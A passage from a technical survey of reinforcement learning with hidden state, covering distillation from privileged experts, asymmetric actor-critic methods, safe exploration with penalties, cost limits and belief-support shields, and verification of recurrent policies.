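The Tiger problem has the same structure. An expert that sees the tiger opens the other door at once and earns 10. A student that copies the expert but can't see the tiger never listens and opens each door half the time, for a mean return of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. An agent that listens until it has heard the tiger three more times behind one door than the other earns 5.16 on average. More data won't help the student, because it is already a perfect copy in the sense of the formula above.

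Distillation can fail even when there is no information to gather. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and a single step. The first action earns 1 in the first state, the second action earns a smaller reward $\epsilon$ in the second state, and anything else earns nothing. One of the two observations fits both states equally well. After that observation the student should always take the first action, but it copies the expert and takes each action half the time. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a sensor as informative as listening in the Tiger problem ($\gamma = 0.7$), it earns 0.18 on average instead of 0.28. The student's training penalizes both mistakes equally, although one loses ten times as much reward as the other.

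### When copying is enough

Cai and colleagues also identify a condition under which distillation works, the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must reveal the first state, and after that the previous state, the action and the new observation must together determine the new state. An agent can then always infer the state from the full history. The condition holds in environments with deterministic transitions and a known starting state, and in $L$-step decodable environments even when $L$ is large and unknown.

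Their algorithm runs the expert and fills in a table that gives the new state for each combination of previous state, action and observation. At each step, the student uses this table to work out the current state and does what the expert would do there. A polynomial number of episodes and polynomial computation are enough to keep the probability of any decoding error in an episode to at most $\varepsilon$.

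In the 20-step combination lock with blank observations, a learner that can't see the state needs half a million tries for an even chance of opening the lock. An expert that sees the state needs at most 40, and the student then only has to repeat the expert's button presses in order.

In tests on eight sets of small random environments that meet the condition, distillation had the highest mean reward in every set. Some of its leads were much smaller than the variation between runs, and these environments had at most three states.

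### A critic that sees the state

An actor-critic method trains two networks. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates the returns they lead to. The finished agent doesn't need the critic, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have:

1. The actor plays some episodes, choosing its actions from the history, while the simulator records the hidden states.
2. The critic learns $Q(h, s, a)$, the expected return if the actor takes action $a$ after history $h$ in state $s$ and then continues with its current policy.
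3. The actor raises the probability of actions that the critic rates above the actor's average.
4. After many repetitions, the designer discards the critic and keeps the actor.

This avoids the frozen-lake failure because the critic evaluates what the actor can do. At the start of the Tiger problem, opening the left door is worth 10 in one state and −100 in the other. The actor's input is the same in both states, so its updates average these values to −45. If the actor's current policy is to wait for a lead of three, listening is worth 5.16 in both states. The actor therefore keeps listening, even though the critic's input includes the tiger's location.

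The critic needs the history as well as the state. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) used a critic whose only input was the state, and later work showed that this biases the actor's updates. The Tiger problem shows the bias clearly because listening changes the agent's belief about the state but not the state itself. For the actor that waits for a lead of three, in the version with a single opening and no discounting, the last column of the table gives the value of listening that a state-only critic would learn by one-step updates.

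| Lead so far | Value of opening the likelier door | True value of listening | Value of listening from a state-only critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −45 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 1 | −6.5 | 6.16 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 6.68 | 7.84 | 5.16 |

At a lead of two, listening again is better, but the state-only critic assigns a higher value to opening the door. It would push the actor's risk per opening from 0.55% towards 3%.

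Even so, the 2017 method did well in its own tests. On a simulated task of picking up objects using image input, a student trained with DAgger learned faster at first but levelled off below the asymmetric actor-critic. The comparison didn't count the experience used to train the expert the student imitated.

### Why the extra information speeds up learning

The history-and-state critic and an ordinary critic lead to the same actor updates if both are perfectly accurate. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, explain why the first is easier to get right. They consider an agent with a fixed memory rule, so that its memory $z$ may not preserve everything useful in the history. For an ordinary critic that learns from $z$ alone, their bound on the error is a sum of four terms:

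$$\varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

The first term comes from limited training and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The second comes from the critic's limited ability to represent the true values, and the third from a mismatch between the situations it trains on and those it uses to update its estimates. More training doesn't reduce the fourth term, aliasing, which grows with the average distance between the belief given the full history, $b(\cdot \mid h)$, and the belief given only the memory, $\hat b(\cdot \mid z)$.

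The aliasing term disappears when the critic also receives the state. In the T-Maze, for example, the one-step method valued the memoryless agent's blue start at 1/2 instead of 2/3 because it treated the two kinds of junction as the same. A critic that is given the reward's location can distinguish them and learn the correct value.

The analysis covers critics that are linear in given features, not deep networks, and it compares upper limits on the error instead of the errors themselves. Lambrechts and colleagues also note that another term in these limits can grow, because the actor's update has to fit advantages that depend on the state using features that depend only on the memory. A better critic can't make up for an actor whose memory no longer holds the colour. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies the same idea to robots that must learn where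 to look, and reports that one-step methods can't learn the values an ordinary critic would need.

The critic doesn't have to see the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the updates stay unbiased if the critic receives the history and any signal $i$ generated from the state, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\big[Q(h, i, a)\big] = Q(h, a).$$

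The signal could be a reading from an extra sensor or the action that an expert that sees the hidden state would take. In the second case, the critic can learn from the expert without the actor having to copy it.

Ebi and colleagues propose two tests for choosing a signal. The first, which can be run before training, predicts both the return and the signal from the history and checks whether the prediction errors are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the history doesn't. The second compares the accuracy of critics trained with and without the signal.

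One experiment applied both tests to a random environment with five state features. The agent saw the first two, and the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Both tests favoured signals that included those last two. Leaving out the irrelevant third feature gave a slightly higher total return over training than showing the critic the full state (123,000 against 119,000), but the standard deviation between runs was about 18,000. On twelve benchmark tasks, critics with selected signals often matched or beat critics with the full state. For six of those tasks, however, the paper shows only the best of the signals tried, which favours the new method.

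### Weighting the critic by the belief

Cai and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture, the usual asymmetric actor-critic can still need more than polynomially many episodes in $\gamma$-observable environments. The conjecture implies that finding a good policy in these environments takes more than polynomial computing time. The method updates the actor only for the histories that came up in the latest episodes, so it can't do that much computation without collecting a lot of data.

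Their alternative updates the actor for every possible window $z$ of recent observations and actions, whether or not it has come up:

$$\pi^{t}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi^{t-1}(a \mid z)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_s \hat b(s \mid z)\, Q^{t-1}(z, s, a)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\hat b$ is an approximate belief. To learn $\hat b$, the algorithm uses policies that see the state to visit every state they can reach reasonably often, and counts the transitions and observations there. The actor can then do a lot of computation on a modest amount of data. Cai and colleagues show that polynomially many episodes are then enough. Golowich and colleagues had left open whether this is also true when the state is hidden during training.

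| Environment | State hidden in training | State visible in training |
|---|---|---|
| $L$-step decodable | Order of $A^L$ episodes in the worst case | Polynomial episodes and computing time |
| $\gamma$-observable | Quasi-polynomial episodes and computing time | Polynomial episodes, quasi-polynomial computing time |

The algorithm drops states that are very hard to reach from its model and redirects their probability to other states. This reduces return only slightly, but the learned belief then assigns those states a probability of zero. If one of them is dangerous, the agent may rule it out when it is the true state, so this belief can't support a proof of zero risk.

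### Random dynamics and the perturbed Block MDP

Most robots fall between these cases. Their cameras usually reveal nearly everything, but not always. Song and colleagues study this middle ground with a model called the $\delta$-perturbed Block MDP. In an ordinary Block MDP, no two states can produce the same observation, so each observation reveals the state. In the perturbed version this holds with probability $1-\delta$ at each step, and otherwise the observation can be anything:

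$$\mathbb{O}_h(x \mid s) = (1-\delta)\,\widetilde{\mathbb{O}}_h(x \mid s) + \delta\, E_h(x \mid s).$$

Here $\widetilde{\mathbb{O}}_h$ gives the clean observations and $E_h$ the arbitrary ones. Song and colleagues prove that the belief based on a window of $L$ frames differs from the full belief by at most $2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$ on average. With 100 states, $\delta = 1\%$ and six frames, this bound is about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2. The result holds however random the transitions are, and it means reinforcement learning on stacked frames can improve as the window grows.

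A distilled student needs more than a good approximation to the belief. It also needs the belief to settle on one state, and this depends on the transitions. If they are deterministic, each new observation adds evidence about the whole trajectory, and the remaining uncertainty soon fades. The student's loss of return relative to the expert is then at most on the order of

$$\delta + H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}.$$

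The first term comes from the early steps, when the student has too few observations to correct for a bad one. Apart from that term, the guarantee is similar to the one for reinforcement learning.

With random transitions, the uncertainty may never fade. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new state at random at every step, as with a tiger that moves before every sound. The student then misreads the state whenever the latest observation is misleading. If this happens in 1% of steps, the student departs from the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes, however long its window. This doesn't hinder reinforcement learning, which only has to find the best response to each observation rather than match an expert that sees the state. Whether the student also earns less than the best possible student depends on the rewards, as in the one-step example of Cai and colleagues.

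### Walker, dog and humanoid

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated walker that has to run and a simulated dog and humanoid that have to walk, all controlled from camera images. They compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and reinforcement learning, usually with windows of three frames, and ran each experiment five times. They included the time spent training the expert in the computing time for distillation.

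Without added noise, DAgger reached the best final return on all three tasks, and did so faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning kept up on the walker but did worse on the dog and the humanoid. Its losses also grew much more with episode length than DAgger's did. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, in which the student saw everything the expert saw, found little such growth. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that the missing information matters more than a shortage of recordings.

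They then added random motor noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and tried windows of two, three and four frames. As the noise rose, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger, and its lead generally widened. Longer windows sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though they took more computing time. They didn't help DAgger.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the mechanism it proposes caused them. When Song and colleagues used trained networks to estimate how quickly old frames stop mattering, the dog task looked hardest, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum there. The noise was also artificial, and none of the tasks required the agent to seek out information.

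### Choosing a better teacher

If the student can't tell two states apart, it helps if the expert acts similarly in both. Song and colleagues trained experts with motor noise between 0.1 and 0.5 and distilled each one in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some experts trained with noise above 0.2 chose actions that were easier to predict from images, and their students did better than the student of the expert trained at 0.2, clearly for the humanoid and slightly for the dog.

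A likely reason is that an expert with unsteady movements has to leave a margin for error, and actions that leave a wide margin tend to work in neighbouring states too. On the frozen lake, such an expert would stay further from the weak ice, but it would have no reason to press a button for information it already has. The extra noise in training brought no benefit when the student's environment had no motor noise.

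Warrington and colleagues go further and retrain the expert. Their method, A2D, alternates between training the student to imitate the expert and adjusting the expert to increase the student's return. The expert learns to go round the lake, even though it can see a safe way across, because the student does better by copying that route. In 20 runs on each of their two small tasks, A2D was the only method that reliably found the best policy for the student. Reinforcement learning from images didn't find it within the training budget.

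Another approach limits what the expert can use. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) both train the expert on a representation that the student can recover from its own observations. The expert loses some of its advantage because it must learn without the information that made its task easy. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) instead gives the student more information, in the form of a plan made from the initial scene.

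The mismatch affects language models as well as robots. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher with access to the solution. It finds that in long chains of reasoning, a teacher that sees the full solution often gives noisier guidance than one that sees only part of it.

### A safe expert can have an unsafe student

Verifying an expert is comparatively easy, because its environment is an ordinary MDP. The student doesn't generally inherit the expert's safety guarantee, because the proof only shows that the expert's action is safe in the actual state, whereas the student must choose an action that is safe in every state it might be in.

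In the Tiger problem, an expert that sees the tiger has zero risk, while its student meets the tiger half the time. Every action the student takes is one that the expert would take in some state that fits the history, but that state may not be the true one. With continuous actions, the student may also take an action that the expert would not take in any of those states. Song and colleagues, like many others, train the student to minimise its squared error, which makes it learn the average of the expert's actions. If the expert steers left round an obstacle in one state and right in another, the average is to drive straight into it.

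A bound on the expert's risk can carry over to the student in a weaker form. If the student's probability of departing from the expert is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, its risk over $H$ steps is at most the expert's risk plus $H\varepsilon$. The bounds of Song and colleagues can serve the same purpose, because they limit the difference between the two policies' whole trajectories, and therefore the difference in their probabilities of reaching a bad state. The added term can easily be much larger than the expert's risk. If the expert's risk is one in a million and the student departs from it in 0.1% of steps, the bound for 100 steps is about 10%.

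An expert's zero-risk guarantee carries over to the student if the student always identifies the state correctly. The table of Cai and colleagues comes close to this because, under the deterministic filter condition, its entries are never wrong, though some may be missing. A designer could make the agent stop when it finds no entry, provided stopping is safe in every state. A neural network trained to imitate the expert outputs an action for every history, including those unlike anything in its training, so it has no equivalent signal for when to stop.

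An actor trained with a state-aware critic has no verified expert whose guarantee it could inherit. It learns to account for its own uncertainty only as far as doing so raises the average return. With either method, a guarantee requires checking the finished policy as it acts on its own observations and memory.

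## Experiments on safe exploration: penalties, cost limits and shields

An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something prevents it, and checking the finished policy cannot prevent harm during training. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent behaves unsafely, limit the average harm the agent may do, or add a shield that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

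| | What the designer supplies | Guarantee during training | Guarantee for the finished policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | A price for each kind of harm | None | None |
| Cost limit | A cost signal and a limit on its expected total | Under some assumptions, the average cost over all the policies tried is close to the limit | None for the last policy |
| Belief-support shield | The bad states and a complete list of possible transitions and observations | Zero risk | Zero risk while the shield is on |

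### Penalties in the reward

A penalty lowers the agent's reward when it causes harm, but the agent will still take some risk if the potential reward is high enough, as in the Tiger problem. When obstacles are hidden, a penalty also teaches the agent to avoid only the obstacles it trained with.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target past two pillars that it couldn't observe. The pillars drifted around the same two places in every episode, so a policy without memory could learn roughly where they were. But the collision penalty didn't depend on how widely a path missed the pillars, and the arm lost reward at every step, so it learned a short path that passed within 9.6 mm of them. When Hao widened the pillars from their training radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, the arm reached its target without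 a collision in fewer than 10% of runs.

Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. A penalty that began before contact worked much better. It was zero when the arm was more than 80 mm from a pillar, and proportional to $((80-d)/80)^2$ at a closer distance of $d$ millimetres. The arm then kept 47.9 mm away and reached its target safely in more than 88% of runs at every radius tested, though its paths were about 19% longer. It had learned a fixed margin that happened to be larger than the extra 25 mm of pillar. It couldn't detect a change in pillar size, so a large enough pillar would still have caused collisions.

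A large penalty can also stop an agent from learning the task at all. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) used a grid world with patches of lava that the agent couldn't see directly. The agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes contained no lava, yet agents trained with PPO mostly learned to stay where they were. Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents behaved similarly on the hidden path, even with a very small penalty.

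### A limit on expected cost

Choosing a penalty means putting a price on harm. It may be easier to decide how much harm is acceptable and let training find the price. The standard model for this is the constrained POMDP, which adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the usual definition. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le d,$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost under policy $\pi$. Most methods combine the two in a Lagrangian,

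$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - d).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as an adjustable penalty. Training alternates between improving the policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$ and updating the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V_c^\pi - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the policy costs too much, $\lambda$ rises and the next policy is more cautious. If it costs less than the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

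The limit applies to an average, so an agent can meet it while taking larger risks some of the time. Suppose the limit in the repeated Tiger game is a 1% chance of meeting the tiger per opening. Waiting for a lead of two carries a risk of 3.0%, and waiting for a lead of three carries a risk of 0.55%. An agent can meet the limit by choosing at random before each opening, waiting for a lead of two 18% of the time and a lead of three otherwise. It then earns slightly more per step than if it always waited for three, but nearly one opening in five has three times the permitted risk.

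Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove the first bounds for learning in constrained POMDPs that cover both lost reward and excess cost after a finite amount of training. Their agent chooses its actions from a window covering the last $l$ steps. They assume that belief contraction shrinks the difference between any two beliefs by at least a fraction $\kappa$ at every step. The reward and cost calculated from windows are then each within

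$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the true values. A designer can allow for this error by training with the stricter limit $d - \delta(l)$, at some loss of reward.

A small error bound can require a long window. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a window of four steps gives an error of up to 12.5, more than the largest possible total cost, which is 10. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes a window of 11 steps. With four actions and five observations, there are about $10^{15}$ possible windows of that length, far too many for an algorithm that stores a value for each.

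The guarantee also covers only the average cost over all the policies tried in training. If half the policies had a cost of twice the limit and the other half had zero cost, the average would equal the limit and the guarantee would hold. Zaccaria and colleagues state that it does not ensure that each policy meets the limit, or that the last one does.

They tested the method on a grid of 49 cells in which the agent has to reach a goal while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. Its moves sometimes go astray, and it receives one of five noisy signals, such as "edge" or "near hazard", instead of its position. To have something to compare the learned policies with, they first used planners that knew the model:

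| Setting | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State visible, cost limit of 0.692 | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| State hidden, no cost limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| State hidden, cost limit of 0.692 | 3.426 | 0.684 |

At the same cost limit, hiding the state lowers the reward by about 18%. With the state hidden, imposing the limit lowers the reward by about 12%. The policy in the last row is a mixture like the one in the Tiger example. It picks one of two policies at random at the start of each episode, and one of these exceeds the limit.

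Among the learned policies, a longer memory improved both reward and safety. When the agent used only its latest observation, it earned a reward of 1.599 and exceeded the cost limit by 0.682. When it also used four earlier steps, it earned 3.329 and exceeded the limit by 0.237, which is still about a third over the limit after 10,000 updates.

### Constrained agents that act from camera images

Deep agents can apply the same Lagrangian idea to tasks with too many windows to list. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. The robots acted from small camera images through a learned world model. During training, a second world model received the hidden state, as did the critics that estimated future reward and cost. The critics also received the agent's own memory, because combining it with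 the state avoids the bias of a critic that sees only the state.

After 4 million steps, the agents' costs were nearly zero and within the limits. On three tasks for which the paper gives figures, the average cost was between 0.43 and 0.83 per 1,000-step episode. LAMBDA, an earlier method, earned similar rewards but broke the limits. Safe-SLAC, another earlier method, broke them considerably and failed two tasks outright. Huang and colleagues also distilled an expert that saw the hidden state into a student agent, which did badly because it lacked the expert's information.

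These results show that constrained training can make unsafe behaviour rare even when the agent sees only images. They don't bound how rare, because each evaluation used ten episodes and the main comparison used three training runs per task. Huang and colleagues also present a theorem that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. It compares the best values achievable with and without access to the state, so the evidence that a policy is safer when trained with privileged information but acting without it comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

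### How the belief-support shield works

A shield removes the choice between reward and safety by making unsafe actions unavailable. Carr and colleagues combined one with deep reinforcement learning as follows:

1. Before training, the designer lists the bad states, the goal states, and all the transitions and observations that are possible. The probabilities can stay unknown.
2. A program uses this list to compute a winning region, from which the agent can reach the goal without any risk.
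3. While the agent acts, a second program updates the belief support after every action and observation.
4. For each available action, the shield looks up all the belief supports that could come next. It allows the action only if every one of them is in the winning region.
5. The agent's network chooses among the allowed actions and learns from the result as usual.

In one of their test problems, Obstacle, an agent crosses a small maze of traps. Its exact starting position and the distance it travels with each move are uncertain, and it observes only whether it is now in a trap or at the exit. At one point, an unshielded agent using a Deep Q-Network could have been in either of two columns of the maze. The network's highest estimate, 784, was for moving south, which was a good move from most of the cells the agent might have been in. The agent moved south and hit a trap. When the only possible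 cells were in the more dangerous column, the network's estimate for the same move was −456. Averaging over the possible cells had produced a high estimate despite the risk. A shield would have blocked the move for as long as any of the dangerous cells remained possible.

A shield that only keeps the agent out of bad states can leave it stuck with no allowed action. Requiring the shield to also keep a route to the goal open prevents this, but doesn't make the agent follow that route, and the proof sets no limit on how long the agent may take to reach the goal.

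### Six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six small problems:

| Problem | Task | States | Seconds to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Cross a maze of traps with an uncertain position | 37 | 2 |
| Refuel | Cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of power | 270 | 6 |
| Rocks | Collect a valuable rock and avoid dangerous ones | 331 | 19 |
| Evade | Reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 142 |
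| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves by one of two exits | 4,705 | 116 |
| Avoid | Reach the far corner while keeping away from patrols | 5,976 | 167 |

The experiments used five learning algorithms: two versions of the Deep Q-Network, PPO, SAC with an LSTM memory, and REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method that updates the policy after complete episodes. The most detailed results are for REINFORCE. The next table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each episode could contain at most one violation.

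| | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software worked. The other rows are more informative. Without a shield, the agent violated the safety requirement in 63% of training episodes, and training did not eliminate the violations.

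The last two rows describe agents that trained with the shield for the first 1,000 episodes. When Carr and colleagues switched it off, the agents often took actions that it had blocked, because they had never experienced the consequences and had no reason to avoid them. In the gradual version, the shield applied at each step with a probability that fell slowly from one to zero. The agents occasionally made a mistake, received a penalty and learned to avoid it, while the shield still prevented most other mistakes. Some of the difference during learning arises because the gradually removed shield was still working part of the time, so the results after learning are better evidence that these agents had learned to behave safely.

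Fading out a shield is useful if the shield is too restrictive, or if the designer wants to analyse the final network without it. But the five violations show that the agent no longer has a zero-risk guarantee. As with any other unshielded agent, the only evidence of its safety comes from testing.

### When safety and sample efficiency go together

The shield also made learning faster in most of these problems. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random hit a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield it could not hit one, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. The shielded learner therefore received the reward for success from the start, while the unshielded one mostly failed. In Avoid, an unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner, where it scored −100, although the best policy scored 991.

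Part of this benefit might have come from the information in the shield's model instead of from blocking actions. To check, Carr and colleagues gave some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. This sped up learning, but less than the shield did. In Obstacle, they also told an unshielded agent which actions the shield would have allowed, but it still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the ordinary observations. An unshielded agent has to learn to use this information before it helps, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions from the first step.

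These comparisons used mostly default settings for the learning algorithms, so better tuning might narrow the gaps in learning speed. When Carr and colleagues made the state fully visible, unshielded REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six problems, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the hidden state. They also gave the agents frequent small rewards, mostly for getting closer to the target. The agents learned faster at first but sometimes performed worse in the end, apparently because these rewards encouraged unshielded agents to take risks.

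In Evade, the shield made little difference. It rarely blocked anything, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative or could scan the grid to locate the other robot. The blocked actions seldom led to a collision, so an unshielded agent lost little by taking them. The reward was also hard to find. An agent acting at random reached the door only 8% of the time with a shield and about 1% without one.

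In Refuel, the shield could lower the return. The rover's movements are uncertain, and the shield makes it turn back and recharge before it risks being stranded. It may therefore need several attempts before it happens to move far enough. In episodes of 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often did by risking an empty battery. The disadvantage faded as Carr and colleagues allowed longer episodes.

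A shield only removes options, so it can't raise the best possible return, but it can raise the return an agent reaches after a given amount of training. This is most likely when unsafe actions would otherwise end many episodes before the agent found any reward. A shield lowers the best possible return when the best policy takes a small risk that the safety requirement forbids. The Tiger problem is the extreme case, since a zero-risk shield would have to block both doors forever. A designer who can accept a 0.55% risk per door opening would do better with a cost limit.

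### Larger problems

Because belief supports can vastly outnumber states, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a problem into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computes a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its borders, where its calculation stops. While the agent acts, each sub-shield receives the states in its part that the agent could be in, and the agent may take only actions that all the sub-shields allow.

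The table compares the computation times for a single shield and for sub-shields. A time-out means the computation took more than 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Problem | States | Single shield | Sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 grid | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | 401 | Time-out | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 grid | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
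| Intercept, 16 × 16 grid | 49,235 | Time-out | 4,601 s |

The number of states does not reliably predict difficulty. Obstacle with 401 states timed out, while Evade with 10,368 did not, probably because the agent in Obstacle observes so little that its belief supports can be very large. The paper reports that shields can now handle problems two orders of magnitude larger, but the sizes it states support only a fivefold increase, from 10,368 states to 49,235. There was also a larger version of Evade, but its full model was too big to build, so its size is unknown.

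Agents with sub-shields had no violations. In the smaller problems, they learned a little more slowly than agents with a single shield. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for single-shield agents, but both reached 95% afterwards. Unshielded agents succeeded in 25% of runs during learning and 40% afterwards.

Dividing a problem among sub-shields can also hide a conflict between possible states. Suppose a designer splits the Tiger problem into one part for each position of the tiger and requires the agent to open one door safely. The first sub-shield allows listening and opening the right door, and the second allows listening and opening the left. Listening is the only action both allow, so the agent stays safe but never opens a door. The safety theorem still holds because it covers only actions that every sub-shield allows. A single shield for the whole problem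 would have shown in advance that no zero-risk solution exists. In the experiments, the researchers chose the divisions by hand for each problem, and they leave finding good divisions automatically to future work.

Another approach describes sets of possible states with formulas instead of listing the states. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) applies this to systems such as a vehicle whose movements have an unknown bias and whose altitude the controller can measure only near a beacon. One formula can cover a whole range of altitudes. The resulting strategies are guaranteed to be safe only for a fixed number of steps.

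### Shields without a complete model

All these shields depend on a correct list of possible transitions. Many environments have no such list, so some researchers learn the shield from data.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see their state but not properties such as friction or gravity, which vary between episodes. A learned model infers the effect of these properties from recent movements. The shield uses the model to predict where each of several actions proposed by the policy would lead, and rejects those that would bring the agent too close to a hazard. The safety margin depends on how wrong the model's recent predictions have been. In simulation, this method led to fewer violations than other methods, even when the hidden properties were outside the range used in training.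 The theory links the model's prediction error to a bound on the average cost per step, so the shield offers a form of bounded risk, unlike the zero risk offered by Carr and colleagues.

Shperberg and colleagues use a simpler method called ShieldPPO. Whenever the agent makes a catastrophic mistake, ShieldPPO stores the state and action in a table, and its shield then blocks that action in that state. In the lava world, ShieldPPO was the only method tested that reliably found the best policy. Of the other safety methods, one that adjusts a penalty with a Lagrangian ended with a negative return, and one that avoids risky outcomes hardly moved. CPO, which enforces a cost limit at each policy update, reached a good but not optimal policy. Ten agents that shared one table found the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

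ShieldPPO stores each mistake and never repeats it, but it can't prevent a mistake the first time. The lava world has about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible arrangements of lava, so there is nearly always a new mistake to make. Storing mistakes can prevent a large share of future harm if a few common situations cause most of it, as they do here, but it is of little use if even one mistake is unacceptable.

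The method also depends on identifying which action was the mistake. If a car goes off a cliff, the fatal action may have been accelerating several seconds earlier, and braking could no longer help by the time the car fell. Shperberg and colleagues assume that a simulator or an expert identifies that action.

A hidden state also makes it hard for the agent to know when a recorded danger applies. The lava experiment mostly avoids this because the agent receives a signal that identifies all but the rarest arrangements of lava. In the Tiger problem, a table could record that opening the left door is fatal when the tiger is on the left, but the agent can't be sure where the tiger is, so it wouldn't know when to apply the entry. If it applied the entry whenever the tiger might be on the left, it would never open the left door. Once it had also opened the right door with the tiger behind it, it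 would never open either door.

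## Verifying a recurrent policy after training

A designer who has trained a recurrent policy without a shield needs another way to find out how likely it is to reach a bad state. This probability is generally too hard to calculate for a recurrent policy, though it can be calculated for a finite-state controller in a known model. The designer can estimate it from test runs, or replace the network with a finite-state controller that behaves similarly and verify the controller.

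### Why the exact risk is out of reach

Different histories usually leave different vectors in a recurrent network's memory, so the number of combinations of state and memory to check grows with the number of histories. The number of possible memory vectors is finite because computers round real numbers, but a vector of 32 numbers with 32 bits each can still take about $10^{308}$ values.

One way round this is to fix the number of steps and "unroll" the network, copying it once per step and joining the copies into a single deep network without loops. A solver can then search for a sequence of observations that leads to a bad action. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that checking every possible sequence is intractable. The solvers also take time exponential in the size of the network,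 and they can't handle LSTMs because they rely on a simple type of unit.

Most existing tools check one decision at a time. In the procedure described in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the designer specifies a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to those produced by an obstacle straight ahead, and an unacceptable output, such as driving forward. The tool either proves that no input in the set leads to that output or finds one that does. Even this single-decision check is NP-hard, and a policy that passes at every step can still fail over a long run because small errors accumulate. The survey's overview lists only two methods that cover recurrent networks. One checks single decisions, and the other is controller extraction.

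With a recurrent network, a check of one decision must also cover the memory vectors the agent might have at that point. Tools that let each number in the vector vary separately include combinations that no history could produce, which causes false alarms. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to recognise the vectors that can occur. They then sample from these to estimate what share leads to an undesired action after a given observation, using enough samples to keep the estimate within a set error of the true share at a set confidence level. They also prove that computing the share exactly is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely.

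This method works on the network itself and gives the share of possible memory vectors that lead to a bad action, rather than a yes-or-no answer. That share can differ greatly from the probability of a bad action in use, because the agent may reach some vectors far more often than others.

### What failure-free runs can establish

Simulation avoids the problem of analysing the memory. If the network fails with probability $p$ in each run, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that brings this down to 5%:

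$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.58% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
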